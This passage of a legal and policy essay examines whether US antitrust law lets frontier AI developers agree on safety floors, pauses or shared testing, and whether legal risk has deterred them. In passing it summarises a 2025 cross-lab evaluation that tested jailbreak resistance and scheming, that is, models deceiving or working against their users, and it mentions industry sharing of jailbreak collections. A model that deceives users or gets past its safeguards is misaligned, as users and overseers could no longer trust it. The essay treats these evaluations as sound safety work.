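Shared testing fits the definition of a joint venture well, because the definition includes experiments, the study of technical phenomena, and the exchange of research information. But the definition explicitly excludes agreements that "restrict or require" a member's participation in other research and development, unless the term is reasonably necessary to stop someone misusing the venture's confidential information. This exclusion covers both the 20% safety minimum, which requires other research, and a cap on capabilities research, which restricts it. The exception doesn't apply because neither term protects confidential information.

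Developers could try to avoid the exclusion by doing the research together. For example, each of the five could give 20% of its research compute to a laboratory that they run jointly and whose results they all share. The compute would then go to the venture's own research, and the agreement would no longer govern what a member does elsewhere. This arrangement would also support the earlier argument that a floor prevents free riding on shared research.

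The company in the sample disclosure has 68 units of research compute, so it would contribute 13.6. It now uses at most 4 for safety, so it would still have to find at least 9.6 more. Subscribers could argue that the laboratory was a disguised way to slow capabilities research, especially if much of the donated compute stood idle. The developers could best reply by listing the laboratory's useful results. This is probably the most defensible way to keep something like the 20% figure under existing law, but it requires more from the companies, since each would give up control of most of its safety research and show the results to its competitors.

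### A standards body and its members

In 2004 Congress extended the same two benefits to organisations that develop voluntary standards. To qualify, an organisation must be open, balance the interests involved, follow fair procedures, offer an appeal and decide by consensus. A body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would have trouble showing balance. One that also gave votes to smaller developers, business customers and independent researchers would have a better chance.

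Even then, the 2004 law benefits the organisation and its full-time staff, and Congress deliberately left out the companies that take part. In *Hydrolevel*, a boiler company used an engineering society's safety code against a competitor. The law might have reduced the society's liability from triple damages to actual damages, but it would not have helped the boiler company. If subscribers sued over an AI standard, they would most want to sue the developers, which have far more money than the standards body.

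The law also covers only work on a voluntary consensus standard, including checks on whether products conform to it. A published recommendation that developers spend 20% of their research compute on safety could qualify. If five developers signed a separate contract to follow the recommendation and fine each other for breaking it, that contract would be their own agreement, not work on the standard, and courts would treat it as an ordinary Section 1 case.

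### Sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further than either of these statutes, because companies that follow its terms do not violate antitrust law at all. They may share information about threats to computer systems and ways to defend against them, and may help each other respond. The protection also covers state antitrust laws, to the extent they are consistent with the federal rules.

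An AI developer could use the Act to warn competitors that someone was trying to steal model weights, the files that contain a trained model's abilities, or that an AI agent had broken into a server. The Act covers only threats to information systems, so it probably wouldn't cover a warning that a model gives good advice on growing a pathogen. It also excludes conduct that only violates a consumer's terms of service. It is therefore unclear whether the Act covers *distillation*, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, because an ordinary customer can sometimes do this by asking many questions.

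Congress expressly excluded boycotts and exchanges about future competitive planning from the Act's protection. The Act therefore does not protect an agreement on a safety floor or a pause, and a meeting about a cyberattack would lose its protection as soon as the participants began discussing release dates.

The Act is also an unreliable basis for a permanent program. It first expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it in November for less than three months. In early 2026 Congress extended it again, until September 30, 2026, so exchanges after that date are protected only if the Act is renewed again. Information that companies shared while the Act was in force remains protected.

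### An agreement sponsored for national defence

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could cover the entire running example. It allows the President, or an official acting for the President, to bring competitors into a *voluntary agreement* when conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence. The Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, so a plan to stop AI systems from attacking hospitals or power grids might qualify. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let companies coordinate the supply of protective equipment and other medical goods during the pandemic.

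The process has several steps:

1. The official finds that the threat exists, and issues rules for developing the agreement after consulting the attorney general and the FTC.
2. The companies negotiate under government supervision, with officials present and a record of what they discuss.
3. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, finds in writing that no agreement with a smaller effect on competition could reasonably achieve the purpose.
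4. The government publishes the finding, and the agreement can then run for up to five years before it needs renewal.

Companies that follow the agreement gain a defence to civil and criminal antitrust cases under federal and similar state laws. They have to prove they kept to its terms, and they lose the defence if their purpose was to violate antitrust law. Subscribers could still sue, but they would have to show the developers had gone beyond the plan.

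The third step would be difficult for the 20% minimum. As under the rule of reason, someone would suggest a common safety test, or publishing each company's share, as a less restrictive way to reach the same goal, but here one official would settle the question before the agreement began. A coordinated pause after a specific dangerous test result might be easier to approve than a permanent minimum, because it would be temporary and an emergency leaves fewer alternatives.

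This route needs no new law, and section 708 does not expire with most of the Act's other powers, but the government must be willing to use it. When AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An administration that suspects the companies of trying to keep out competitors is unlikely to sponsor the same plan under section 708.

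### Asking for a law

Competitors may lobby together, even for a law that would hurt their rivals. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads paid for a publicity campaign against the trucking industry and helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply, whatever the railroads' motives. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended the rule to lobbying executive branch officials, so lawyers call it the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine.

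Five developers can therefore jointly write and campaign for a bill that requires every frontier company to devote 20% of its research compute to safety. Huamani reports that even the plaintiffs in *Buist* do not object to that.

The doctrine does not protect a restraint that the companies impose themselves while they wait for the government to act. The Washington defence lawyers who stopped taking cases in 1983 also wanted government action, but in *Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* the Supreme Court distinguished them from the railroads. The railroads had sought legislation that would restrain trade, whereas the lawyers restrained trade themselves to get legislation. A pause that developers agreed to keep up until Congress passed a safety bill would be unprotected for the same reason.

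Talks that mix lobbying with discussion of developers' own plans are a practical danger. To draft a sensible bill, developers need to discuss what a minimum would cost them, but they could also use those figures to coordinate without a law. Under *Pennington*, a judge may admit evidence of lobbying if it helps to show the purpose of other conduct, so developers would be wise to keep lobbying meetings separate from any meeting about their own research plans.

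### Acting under a state's policy or a federal regulator

A state can replace competition with its own policy, because Congress did not write the Sherman Act to control state governments. The Supreme Court established this in *Parker v. Brown* (1943), which concerned a California program that kept raisins off the market to support their price. Under *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), private companies that carry out such a policy can share the state's immunity only if the state clearly expresses the policy and actively supervises what the companies do.

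Supervision gives immunity only if the supervisor examines the substance of a decision and can veto or change it. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board made up mostly of practising dentists had ordered teeth-whitening businesses to close. The Supreme Court refused the board immunity because no neutral state official had reviewed the orders.

If California passed a law that authorised developers to agree on a safety minimum and gave an agency the power to revise that minimum, the running example would have a good claim to immunity from federal antitrust law. California's existing frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not authorise them to make agreements with each other. State-action immunity would not protect developers in Europe.

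Federal regulation can also displace antitrust law, but courts are reluctant to find that it has unless the statute says so. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused investment banks of colluding over new share offerings. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the Securities and Exchange Commission had clear power over the conduct, was actively using it, and would have faced a serious conflict if antitrust juries had second-guessed its rules on a central part of the securities markets. No federal agency has comparable power over how developers train AI models, and voluntary testing by a government institute creates no regulatory requirements that antitrust law could conflict with.

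### When officials merely approve

An agreement among developers is not exempt from antitrust law just because the government knows about it and likes it, as *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) established. In the mid-1930s, large oil companies in the Midwest each chose small refiners and bought their surplus gasoline to keep it from pushing prices down. The companies said that federal officials had encouraged efforts to stabilise the industry. Congress had provided an exemption through codes approved by the President, but the companies had never obtained that approval for their buying programs.

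The Supreme Court held that officials who "winked at" the programs could not have made them lawful. Because Congress had set out a method for obtaining immunity, "None other would suffice." Section 708 similarly gives a president who wants AI developers to coordinate a formal procedure to use, and if nobody used it, a court would ask why.

Two disputes over vehicle emissions tested a different arrangement, in which companies made their commitments to a state regulator. In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter greenhouse gas limits than the first Trump administration was planning. The Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry the next month. A department lawyer later told Congress that political appointees had ordered the inquiry the day after the President attacked the deal on Twitter. The department denied a political motive and closed the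 inquiry in February 2020 without taking action.

The carmakers could argue strong defences: that each had made its own bargain with California, that talking to a regulator was petitioning the government, and that the state was setting its own policy. The case is encouraging for AI developers, but it is not a precedent because it ended before a court considered these defences.

California's involvement in the Clean Truck Partnership of 2023 did not prevent an antitrust investigation. Truck and engine makers and their trade association promised the state that they would meet its rules on zero-emission trucks even if a court challenge to the rules succeeded. In return, California gave them more time and flexibility on other standards. The FTC investigated the partnership as a possible agreement between competitors to limit sales of conventional trucks. It closed the investigation in August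 2025 after the four largest heavy-truck makers and the association promised not to enforce the partnership or join similar ones.

Again no court ruled, and the manufacturers had their own reasons for wanting to escape their commitments. By then Congress had revoked the federal permission behind California's rules, and the same four companies were suing the state. But the promise to comply regardless of the law was a real legal weakness. A company that obeys a valid rule can cite the rule as the reason for its conduct. Without the rule, it can cite only its promise, and a promise that competitors made alongside each other looks much more like a horizontal agreement.

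AI developers who signed a safety floor with California could reduce this risk by signing separately, letting the state choose the percentage, and ending the commitment if the state lost its authority to require it. A federal government that disliked California's policy could still use antitrust law against them, as it did against the companies that cooperated with the state in both cases.

### The White House accord

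On September 29, 2026, eleven days after the *Buist* plaintiffs sued, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI division. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks to which they committed:

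- controls on each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including on whether it hacks into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, but it creates no legal requirements.

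Six companies signed one document, so a plaintiff could prove an agreement without plus factors. But the plaintiff would have no restraint of trade to challenge. The accord doesn't limit the pace of development or set a minimum budget, and a company is still free to compete when an auditor checks whether its own controls work. This part of the accord would very probably be lawful even without the President's signature.

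The signature would add little protection if the companies used their regular meetings to adopt the 20% minimum. The Justice Department would find it awkward to sue over a program that the President had praised, but subscribers and states could sue immediately, and under *Socony-Vacuum* his approval would not be a defence. A later administration could also decide to prosecute. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a criminal case, so an agreement made in the autumn of 2026 could be prosecuted until at least the autumn of 2031, well into the next presidential term.

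Nvidia's presence at these meetings adds a complication because it sells chips to the other participants. Any discussion of which developers deserve chips would raise the risk of a supplier boycott, the most dangerous of the enforcement methods listed earlier.

The accord has one legal use, which is to give developers an explanation other than collusion for acting alike. If several developers appoint outside evaluators in the same month, each can say that it did so because the White House asked. In *Musical Instruments*, pressure from a large retailer explained why guitar makers had adopted similar policies, and pressure from a president is at least as good an explanation. The accord would not explain a simultaneous cut in capabilities research, which it does not mention. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction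 to press ahead.

### Why a floor set by law is different

In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that rent ceilings in Berkeley, California, were a form of price fixing. The Supreme Court rejected this because the city had imposed the ceilings and the landlords had not agreed on anything. Obeying the same law does not by itself make people conspirators. Similarly, if a statute required every frontier developer to spend 20% of its research compute on safety, the developers' compliance would not be an agreement, so a court would not have to decide whether the minimum harmed competition or whether safety excused it.

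However, the government has to make the decision itself. New York once required liquor shops to charge at least 12% more than the price their wholesaler had posted, but let wholesalers post whatever price they liked. In *324 Liquor Corp. v. Duffy* (1987), the Court held that this violated the Sherman Act, because the state had given private companies the power to set retail prices and did not supervise how they used it. A state law that required AI developers to agree on a minimum safety standard and follow it would have the same defect. Congress could authorise such an agreement, but it would be safer to do so explicitly than to rely on a court to infer its permission.

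On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed an outline for legislation on frontier AI. His September essay had asked for government help with coordination between companies. The new outline relies much more on direct legal duties, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess each frontier model when it starts training the model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
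- **Testing.** Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would have roughly the access of an employee to check safety practices.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build still more capable ones.
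- **Pacing.** A company could not train or deploy a model above a certain level of ability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The antitrust risk of the speed limit depends on who sets it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days on its own. Section 1 does not apply to Anthropic's waiting period because the company acted alone. If five developers agreed on 60 days, they would be coordinating a pause in one kind of research and taking on the antitrust risk of doing so, whereas they would only be complying with the law if Congress ordered the same wait.

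A law would also cover companies that refuse to sign a safety agreement. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei, who argues that one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk. In the two-firm game described earlier, firms that agree privately on a safety floor have to deter cheating with fines that a court might not enforce, while a regulator can stop a training run.

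Amodei's outline does not include a minimum share of compute. In a second post, Parekh explains that Amodei once considered limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research, but now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do, because they reward a company for making its models safer. These thresholds avoid the main weakness of the 20% minimum, which is that it measures spending, but they depend on tests that do not yet exist for every danger.

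OpenAI took a different approach the same day. Parekh reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on AI capabilities that would be raised as safeguards are shown to work, but proposed no government role or means of enforcement. If competitors adopted shared limits on that basis, the limits would rest only on their agreement with each other, which would be subject to Section 1.

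Congress has not enacted Amodei's plan. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Stanton reports that their leaders want to pass AI legislation. But President Trump has resisted new AI rules, and Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton to expect a veto. A state could act sooner, and Amodei also intends his principles to guide state laws.

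Even a good statute would protect only the conduct it required. If Congress set a waiting period of 60 days and the five developers privately agreed to wait 90, the statute would not protect their agreement to wait the extra 30 days.

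## Whether legal risk has in fact deterred safety agreements

No group of AI developers has publicly agreed to spend at least a fixed share of their compute on safety. Fear of antitrust law could explain this, but so could a preference for spending the compute on something else. The best evidence of deterrence would be a developer naming an agreement that it wanted but its lawyers stopped. General complaints about legal uncertainty are weaker evidence, and the absence of an agreement is the weakest because it fits every explanation equally well.

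### What developers say about their lawyers

Developers have asked for clearer rules for years. Felstead quotes Anthropic as writing that clarity on antitrust "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing information about AI risks. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, repeated the request to a House subcommittee in June, asking for guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). These requests are weak evidence that legal risk has deterred agreements, because none of them identifies an agreement that the companies gave up, and a company would also like legal protection for things it intends to do anyway.

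The requests of autumn 2026 are stronger evidence of deterrence, because making them had drawbacks. Amodei's request for a waiver gave the plaintiffs in *Buist* an argument, and the administration criticised the industry's later request for an exemption. But OpenAI saw no need for a waiver before working with its rivals on safety.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in August 2026, reports that employees of some leading developers frequently cite their in-house lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not cooperating more. The article describes how these concerns can prevent cooperation without any lawsuit. A researcher finds a weakness that probably affects a rival's model too, but needs a legal review before contacting the rival. The review takes time, so a busy researcher may never ask for one.

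This is plausible, but the employees spoke off the record, and the article names no company or abandoned project. Its authors had also developed a legislative proposal on the subject and given input on the bill they recommend. They acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Their account is moderate evidence that legal risk deters contact between researchers, but much weaker evidence that it deters agreement on a safety floor, which senior executives would negotiate with lawyers present.

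The most direct evidence concerns distillation, the copying of a model by training another model on its answers. Early in 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed information showing that Chinese developers were doing this on an industrial scale. One company may see only part of such an operation, so companies can detect it more easily by comparing suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of use. But Just Security quotes Meserole's testimony that the Forum's members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation. He added that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

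Here a named person identifies a conversation that did not happen and gives the reason. Commercial incentives cannot easily explain why it did not happen, since every developer loses when someone copies its model. Still, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, Bloomberg reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information to detect distillation but remained unsure how much they could share.

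They had reason to be cautious, because countering distillation could mean jointly refusing to serve certain customers, which would raise the risk of a boycott claim. The episode is good evidence that antitrust advice can stop frontier developers from discussing something they want to do, but it does not show whether they also wanted a safety floor.

Lawyers can be more cautious than the law requires. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share cyber threat information with competitors because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies said that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of such information. A company's fear of antitrust liability is therefore evidence of deterrence even if a court would have approved the agreement.

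### The 2025 joint evaluation

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and both published their results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It accessed the Claude models through the public interface for developers. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

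OpenAI looked at four kinds of behaviour:

- **Conflicting instructions.** The Claude models did well at following their operator's instructions when a user tried to override them.
- **Jailbreaks.** They resisted attempts to get around their safeguards less well than o3 and o4-mini did.
- **Invented facts.** They refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in this test. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers.
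- **Scheming.** On tests of whether a model would deceive or work against the people using it, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best.

Anthropic's tests found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, meaning no strong tendency to act against their developers' intentions. But Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Anthropic wanted the exercise to help "establish production-ready best practices" for such tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

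The exercise is evidence against a strong version of the fifth premise, because two direct competitors cooperated without an exemption about eight months after the agencies had withdrawn their guidelines. For this project at least, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, was too pessimistic when it predicted in 2024 that cautious legal teams would be unlikely to allow significant cooperation between ordinary employees of rival developers.

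Felstead treats the exercise's restriction to released models as a possible sign that legal risk deterred the companies, and the International Center for Law & Economics repeats the suggestion without adding evidence. OpenAI's account of the exercise does not give antitrust as a reason. TechBriefly reports that the companies left out GPT-5 because OpenAI had not yet released it, but this does not explain why they included only released models.

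Commercial secrecy explains the limit at least as well as legal risk does. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that on August 1, before the results of the joint evaluation came out, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude after finding that OpenAI's engineers were using Anthropic's coding tool to test GPT-5. Anthropic's terms prohibit using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI replied that such access allowed standard benchmarking and safety improvements. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the dispute had nothing to do with the joint evaluation. Even so, a company that objects to how a rival uses its released model has an obvious reason not to share an unreleased one.

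Fortune (2026) wrote that the two companies had at times evaluated each other's models before release, but OpenAI, which took part in the 2025 exercise, described it as limited to released models. If the companies tested unreleased models on another occasion, antitrust law did not prevent it. The limit in 2025 is therefore very weak evidence of deterrence. If a company had refused an offer to test an unreleased model and its lawyer had cited antitrust risk, that would be much stronger evidence.

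### Cooperation that went ahead

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 is the best-documented case of cooperation between developers. All of the Forum's members signed it. They now number six: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

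| Kind of information | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways to defeat safeguards |
| Threats | Who is trying to steal or tamper with a model, and how |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help build weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act by itself |

By February 2026 the members had used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks, details of security flaws and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the exchange to develop guidance on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either a harmless or a dangerous purpose. The Forum planned to try sharing information with developers outside its membership, which does not include SpaceXAI or any startup.

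Legal caution may have slowed the agreement but did not stop it. The Forum had a mandate to set up information sharing from its launch in July 2023, so the agreement took 20 months. For about a year of that, the Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers to define what the companies could share and to put legal protections in place. It has not published how much of that work concerned antitrust, and the companies also had to protect trade secrets and keep dangerous information from spreading.

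Members have also worked on common standards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), in May 2025 the Forum described an emerging industry consensus on a biosafety threshold, the point at which a model's abilities in biology may call for more testing or stronger safeguards. The Forum has also allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and testing. None of this cooperation requires a company to spend a fixed share of compute or delay a product. It therefore shows that the law permits milder agreements, but not that a compute floor would be equally safe legally.

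The companies accused in *Buist* signed the White House accord in September 2026 even though the antitrust suit was pending. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other". But the accord carried little antitrust risk, since it does not limit how fast any company develops AI.

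### What the agencies have done

Neither US antitrust agency has publicly brought a case against safety cooperation between AI developers. The closest thing to a threat came in September 2026, when FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he was suspicious of companies seeking an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he described this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Suspicion of such requests does not imply a plan to prosecute shared testing. In 2024, Ferguson voted against withdrawing the agencies' guidelines on collaboration.

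The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic later that month, but it concerns possible harm to consumers (Ruberry 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). It is not an antitrust case about cooperation on safety.

The lack of enforcement is better evidence of the agencies' views on some agreements than on others. The joint evaluation and the Forum's agreement were both public, so the agencies could have challenged them and chose not to. Nobody has adopted a floor or a binding pause, so the agencies have had neither to challenge. Their inaction could mean that they would tolerate a floor, or that developers have not adopted one for fear of enforcement.

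### Other reasons for the missing floor

A developer can spend 20% of its research compute on safety without consulting a competitor. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a team studying how to control superhuman AI. People familiar with the team later told reporters that it never got that much. When Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Felstead).

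Commercial pressure can explain that failure, but antitrust law cannot, because OpenAI had made the promise alone. The same pressure might make a company want a mutual floor, since it would bind rivals too, or prefer no floor at all. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some work and that both it and Anthropic were releasing models to selected partners first. Neither company was stopping, however, and those steps were much smaller sacrifices than giving up a seventh of their capabilities research, as the company in the earlier sample disclosure might have to do under a 20% floor.

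Personal hostility also makes bargaining harder. Altman called one of Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising campaigns "clearly dishonest", and he and Amodei refused to hold hands for a group photograph with India's prime minister, according to Fortune. The feud did not stop the two from later supporting the same slowdown within hours of each other.

A floor would also require developers to let someone inspect how they divide their compute, which they guard closely, and to agree on what counts as safety research. Research on making a model follow instructions, for example, can make the model both safer and easier to sell. Without a shared definition and a trusted auditor, a developer could not tell whether its competitors were complying. Anthropic did not promise independent evaluators ongoing access until September 2026, and no industry-wide system for auditing compute existed before then.

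Foreign competition gives American developers another reason to hesitate to agree to a floor. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months but that distillation had helped cut that lead to 4 to 6 months. If a floor delayed American models by two months a year while foreign developers kept their pace, it would use up a third to a half of the remaining lead in its first year. The loss would be smaller if foreign developers depend on copying American models, because the delay would leave them less to copy. An American antitrust exemption would not remove this worry, because it would not require Chinese developers to join the floor.

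The evidence supports a limited version of the fifth premise. Antitrust advice has probably slowed and narrowed exchanges between developers' researchers, and it has clearly affected their discussions of distillation. Amodei's request for a waiver is serious evidence that at least one company felt constrained from coordinating a slowdown. There is no comparable evidence for a 20% floor. No developer has published a draft of one, described a failed negotiation over one, or produced a legal opinion against one.

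### What happened to the climate alliances

Banks, insurers and fund managers formed climate alliances that resembled a mild safety floor. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, for example, began in 2021 with United Nations support, and its members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. Each bank set its own interim targets, and the alliance could not fine a bank that missed them.

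The clearest evidence that companies fear antitrust liability when they cooperate comes from insurers. When Munich Re left the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in March 2023, it said that insurers could do very little to pursue the alliance's goal together without "material antitrust risks". In May, 23 state attorneys general wrote to the alliance's members to question whether it complied with antitrust law, and several more large insurers left within weeks. No AI developer has publicly given a legal reason for leaving a specific agreement on minimum safety standards, as Munich Re did for the alliance. Antitrust risk is an easy reason to give in public, so Munich Re may have had other reasons too.

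Fund managers and banks faced several kinds of pressure at once. The House Judiciary Committee began investigating investors' climate groups in 2022, demanded documents, and accused the groups in a 2024 staff report of forming a "climate cartel". In *Texas v. BlackRock*, filed in November 2024, Texas and ten other states allege that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street used their large shareholdings in coal companies to reduce coal production. The states cite the fund managers' membership of climate groups as evidence. The Justice Department and the FTC filed a statement supporting the states in May 2025, and a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed that August.

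The six largest American banks left the Banking Alliance between December 6, 2024, and January 7, 2025. No court had found the alliance unlawful. The banks left a few weeks after the Texas lawsuit, in which they were not defendants, but also after Donald Trump's election, so the timing cannot show which mattered more.

Texas had also been reviewing whether alliance members could keep underwriting the state's public bonds, under a law against companies that boycott the fossil fuel industry. It ended its reviews of several banks after they left the alliance. A bank that left to protect its bond business was responding to political pressure, so an antitrust exemption would not have kept it in. HSBC and Barclays left in the summer of 2025, after most of the large American members had, and the alliance closed in October.

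A company that fears a treble-damages suit needs protection that binds private plaintiffs, while one that fears losing government contracts or a president's goodwill needs officials to approve of what it is doing. The administration's answer to AI developers' request for an exemption gives them reason to worry about both. Six companies signed the White House accord even though it gave no protection from lawsuits, so the President's approval was apparently enough for an agreement with so little legal risk.

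### Why a small risk can be enough

A developer may refuse to join a safety floor even if it expects to win in court. Consider an invented case in which five developers adopt a floor and 50 million subscribers each pay $240 a year. The subscribers prove that the floor made a year's service worth 5% less:

- Each subscriber lost $12, so together they lost $600 million.
- Trebling raises the award to $1.8 billion.
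- The plaintiffs may collect the full $1.8 billion from any one of the five.

A developer that pays more than its share cannot recover the excess from the others, because the Supreme Court rejected such claims in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981). This gives each defendant a reason to settle early. If four of the developers settled for $100 million each, the court would subtract $400 million from the trebled award, and the last developer could still owe $1.4 billion.

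Now suppose one developer expects to gain $50 million from the floor and sees only a 2% chance of having to pay the full award. Its expected loss is $36 million. If defending the case would cost another $30 million, win or lose, the total is $66 million and the developer should refuse to join. With single damages, the expected loss would fall to $12 million and the total to $42 million, so joining would be worthwhile.

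The calculation leaves out the public's gain from a safer industry because the developer does not receive it, though that gain could be many times larger than $50 million. It also leaves out the incentives of the lawyer who has to approve the plan. That lawyer may lose their job if an agreement they approved leads to a billion-dollar lawsuit, but will probably face no consequences for blocking a useful one.

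Frontier developers accept legal risk when they expect to keep the reward, as with a better model. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books to train its models. Companies that spend many billions of dollars on data centres could also afford an award of $1.8 billion. But much of the benefit of a safety floor goes to other people, so a smaller legal risk can deter developers from agreeing to one.

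### A lawsuit from the other side

Developers also face legal risk if they keep developing advanced AI. On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

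This suit gives developers a reason to be more careful but not to act together, because each could respond by changing its own conduct. If the five companies settled by promising one another to slow down, their subscribers could challenge the settlement as a horizontal agreement. A court order to each company would not raise that antitrust problem.

A developer that wanted to reduce its risk in both kinds of lawsuit would slow down alone and bear the whole commercial cost while its competitors carried on.

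## Whether rivals free to coordinate would choose more safety

An antitrust exemption would let AI developers agree on how much safety work to do, but it would not require them to do more. Rivals sometimes agree to do less, as German carmakers did when they agreed not to clean exhaust better than the law required. Economists have studied this problem mainly in sustainability agreements. Like sustainability, safety costs the producer money and partly benefits people who never buy the product.

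### Coordinating on quality

Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, modelled two firms whose buyers will pay more for a sustainable product. Each firm first decides how much to invest in sustainability, then how much to produce. If firm 1 offers sustainability *v*₁ and output *q*₁, while its rival produces *q*₂, firm 1 can charge

*p*₁ = *a* + *v*₁ − *q*₁ − γ*q*₂.

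Here *a* is the basic strength of demand, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is higher the more alike the products are. The investment costs *rv*₁²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Write *A* for *a* minus the cost of making one unit. If the firms compete throughout, each chooses

*v* = 4*A* / [*r*(2 − γ)(2 + γ)² − 4].

If they agree on sustainability but still compete on output, each chooses

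*v* = 2*A* / [*r*(2 + γ)² − 2].

The firms could also coordinate only their output, or both decisions. With *A* = 100, *r* = 2 and γ = 0.5, the four possibilities give the following results.

| What the firms coordinate | Sustainability of each product | Output of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 33.3 | 44.4 |
| Nothing | 27.1 | 50.8 |
| Both | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Sustainability only | 19.0 | 47.6 |

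The ranking by sustainability holds for all values the basic model allows. A competing firm invests partly to take customers from its rival. When both firms invest, those gains cancel out but the costs remain, so the firms profit from agreeing to invest less. In this example, an agreement on sustainability lowers each firm's earnings from sales by about 318 but saves it about 373 in investment.

An agreement on output has the opposite effect. It raises the profit on each customer, so firms have more reason to compete for customers, and they can do so only through sustainability. But the agreement is an ordinary cartel, and buyers usually lose more from the higher prices than they gain from the better product. *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare* (Schinkel, Spiegel and Treuren, 2022) extends the model to investments that also change production costs. It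 finds that any output agreement that would help buyers would reduce the firms' profits, so the firms would not sign it.

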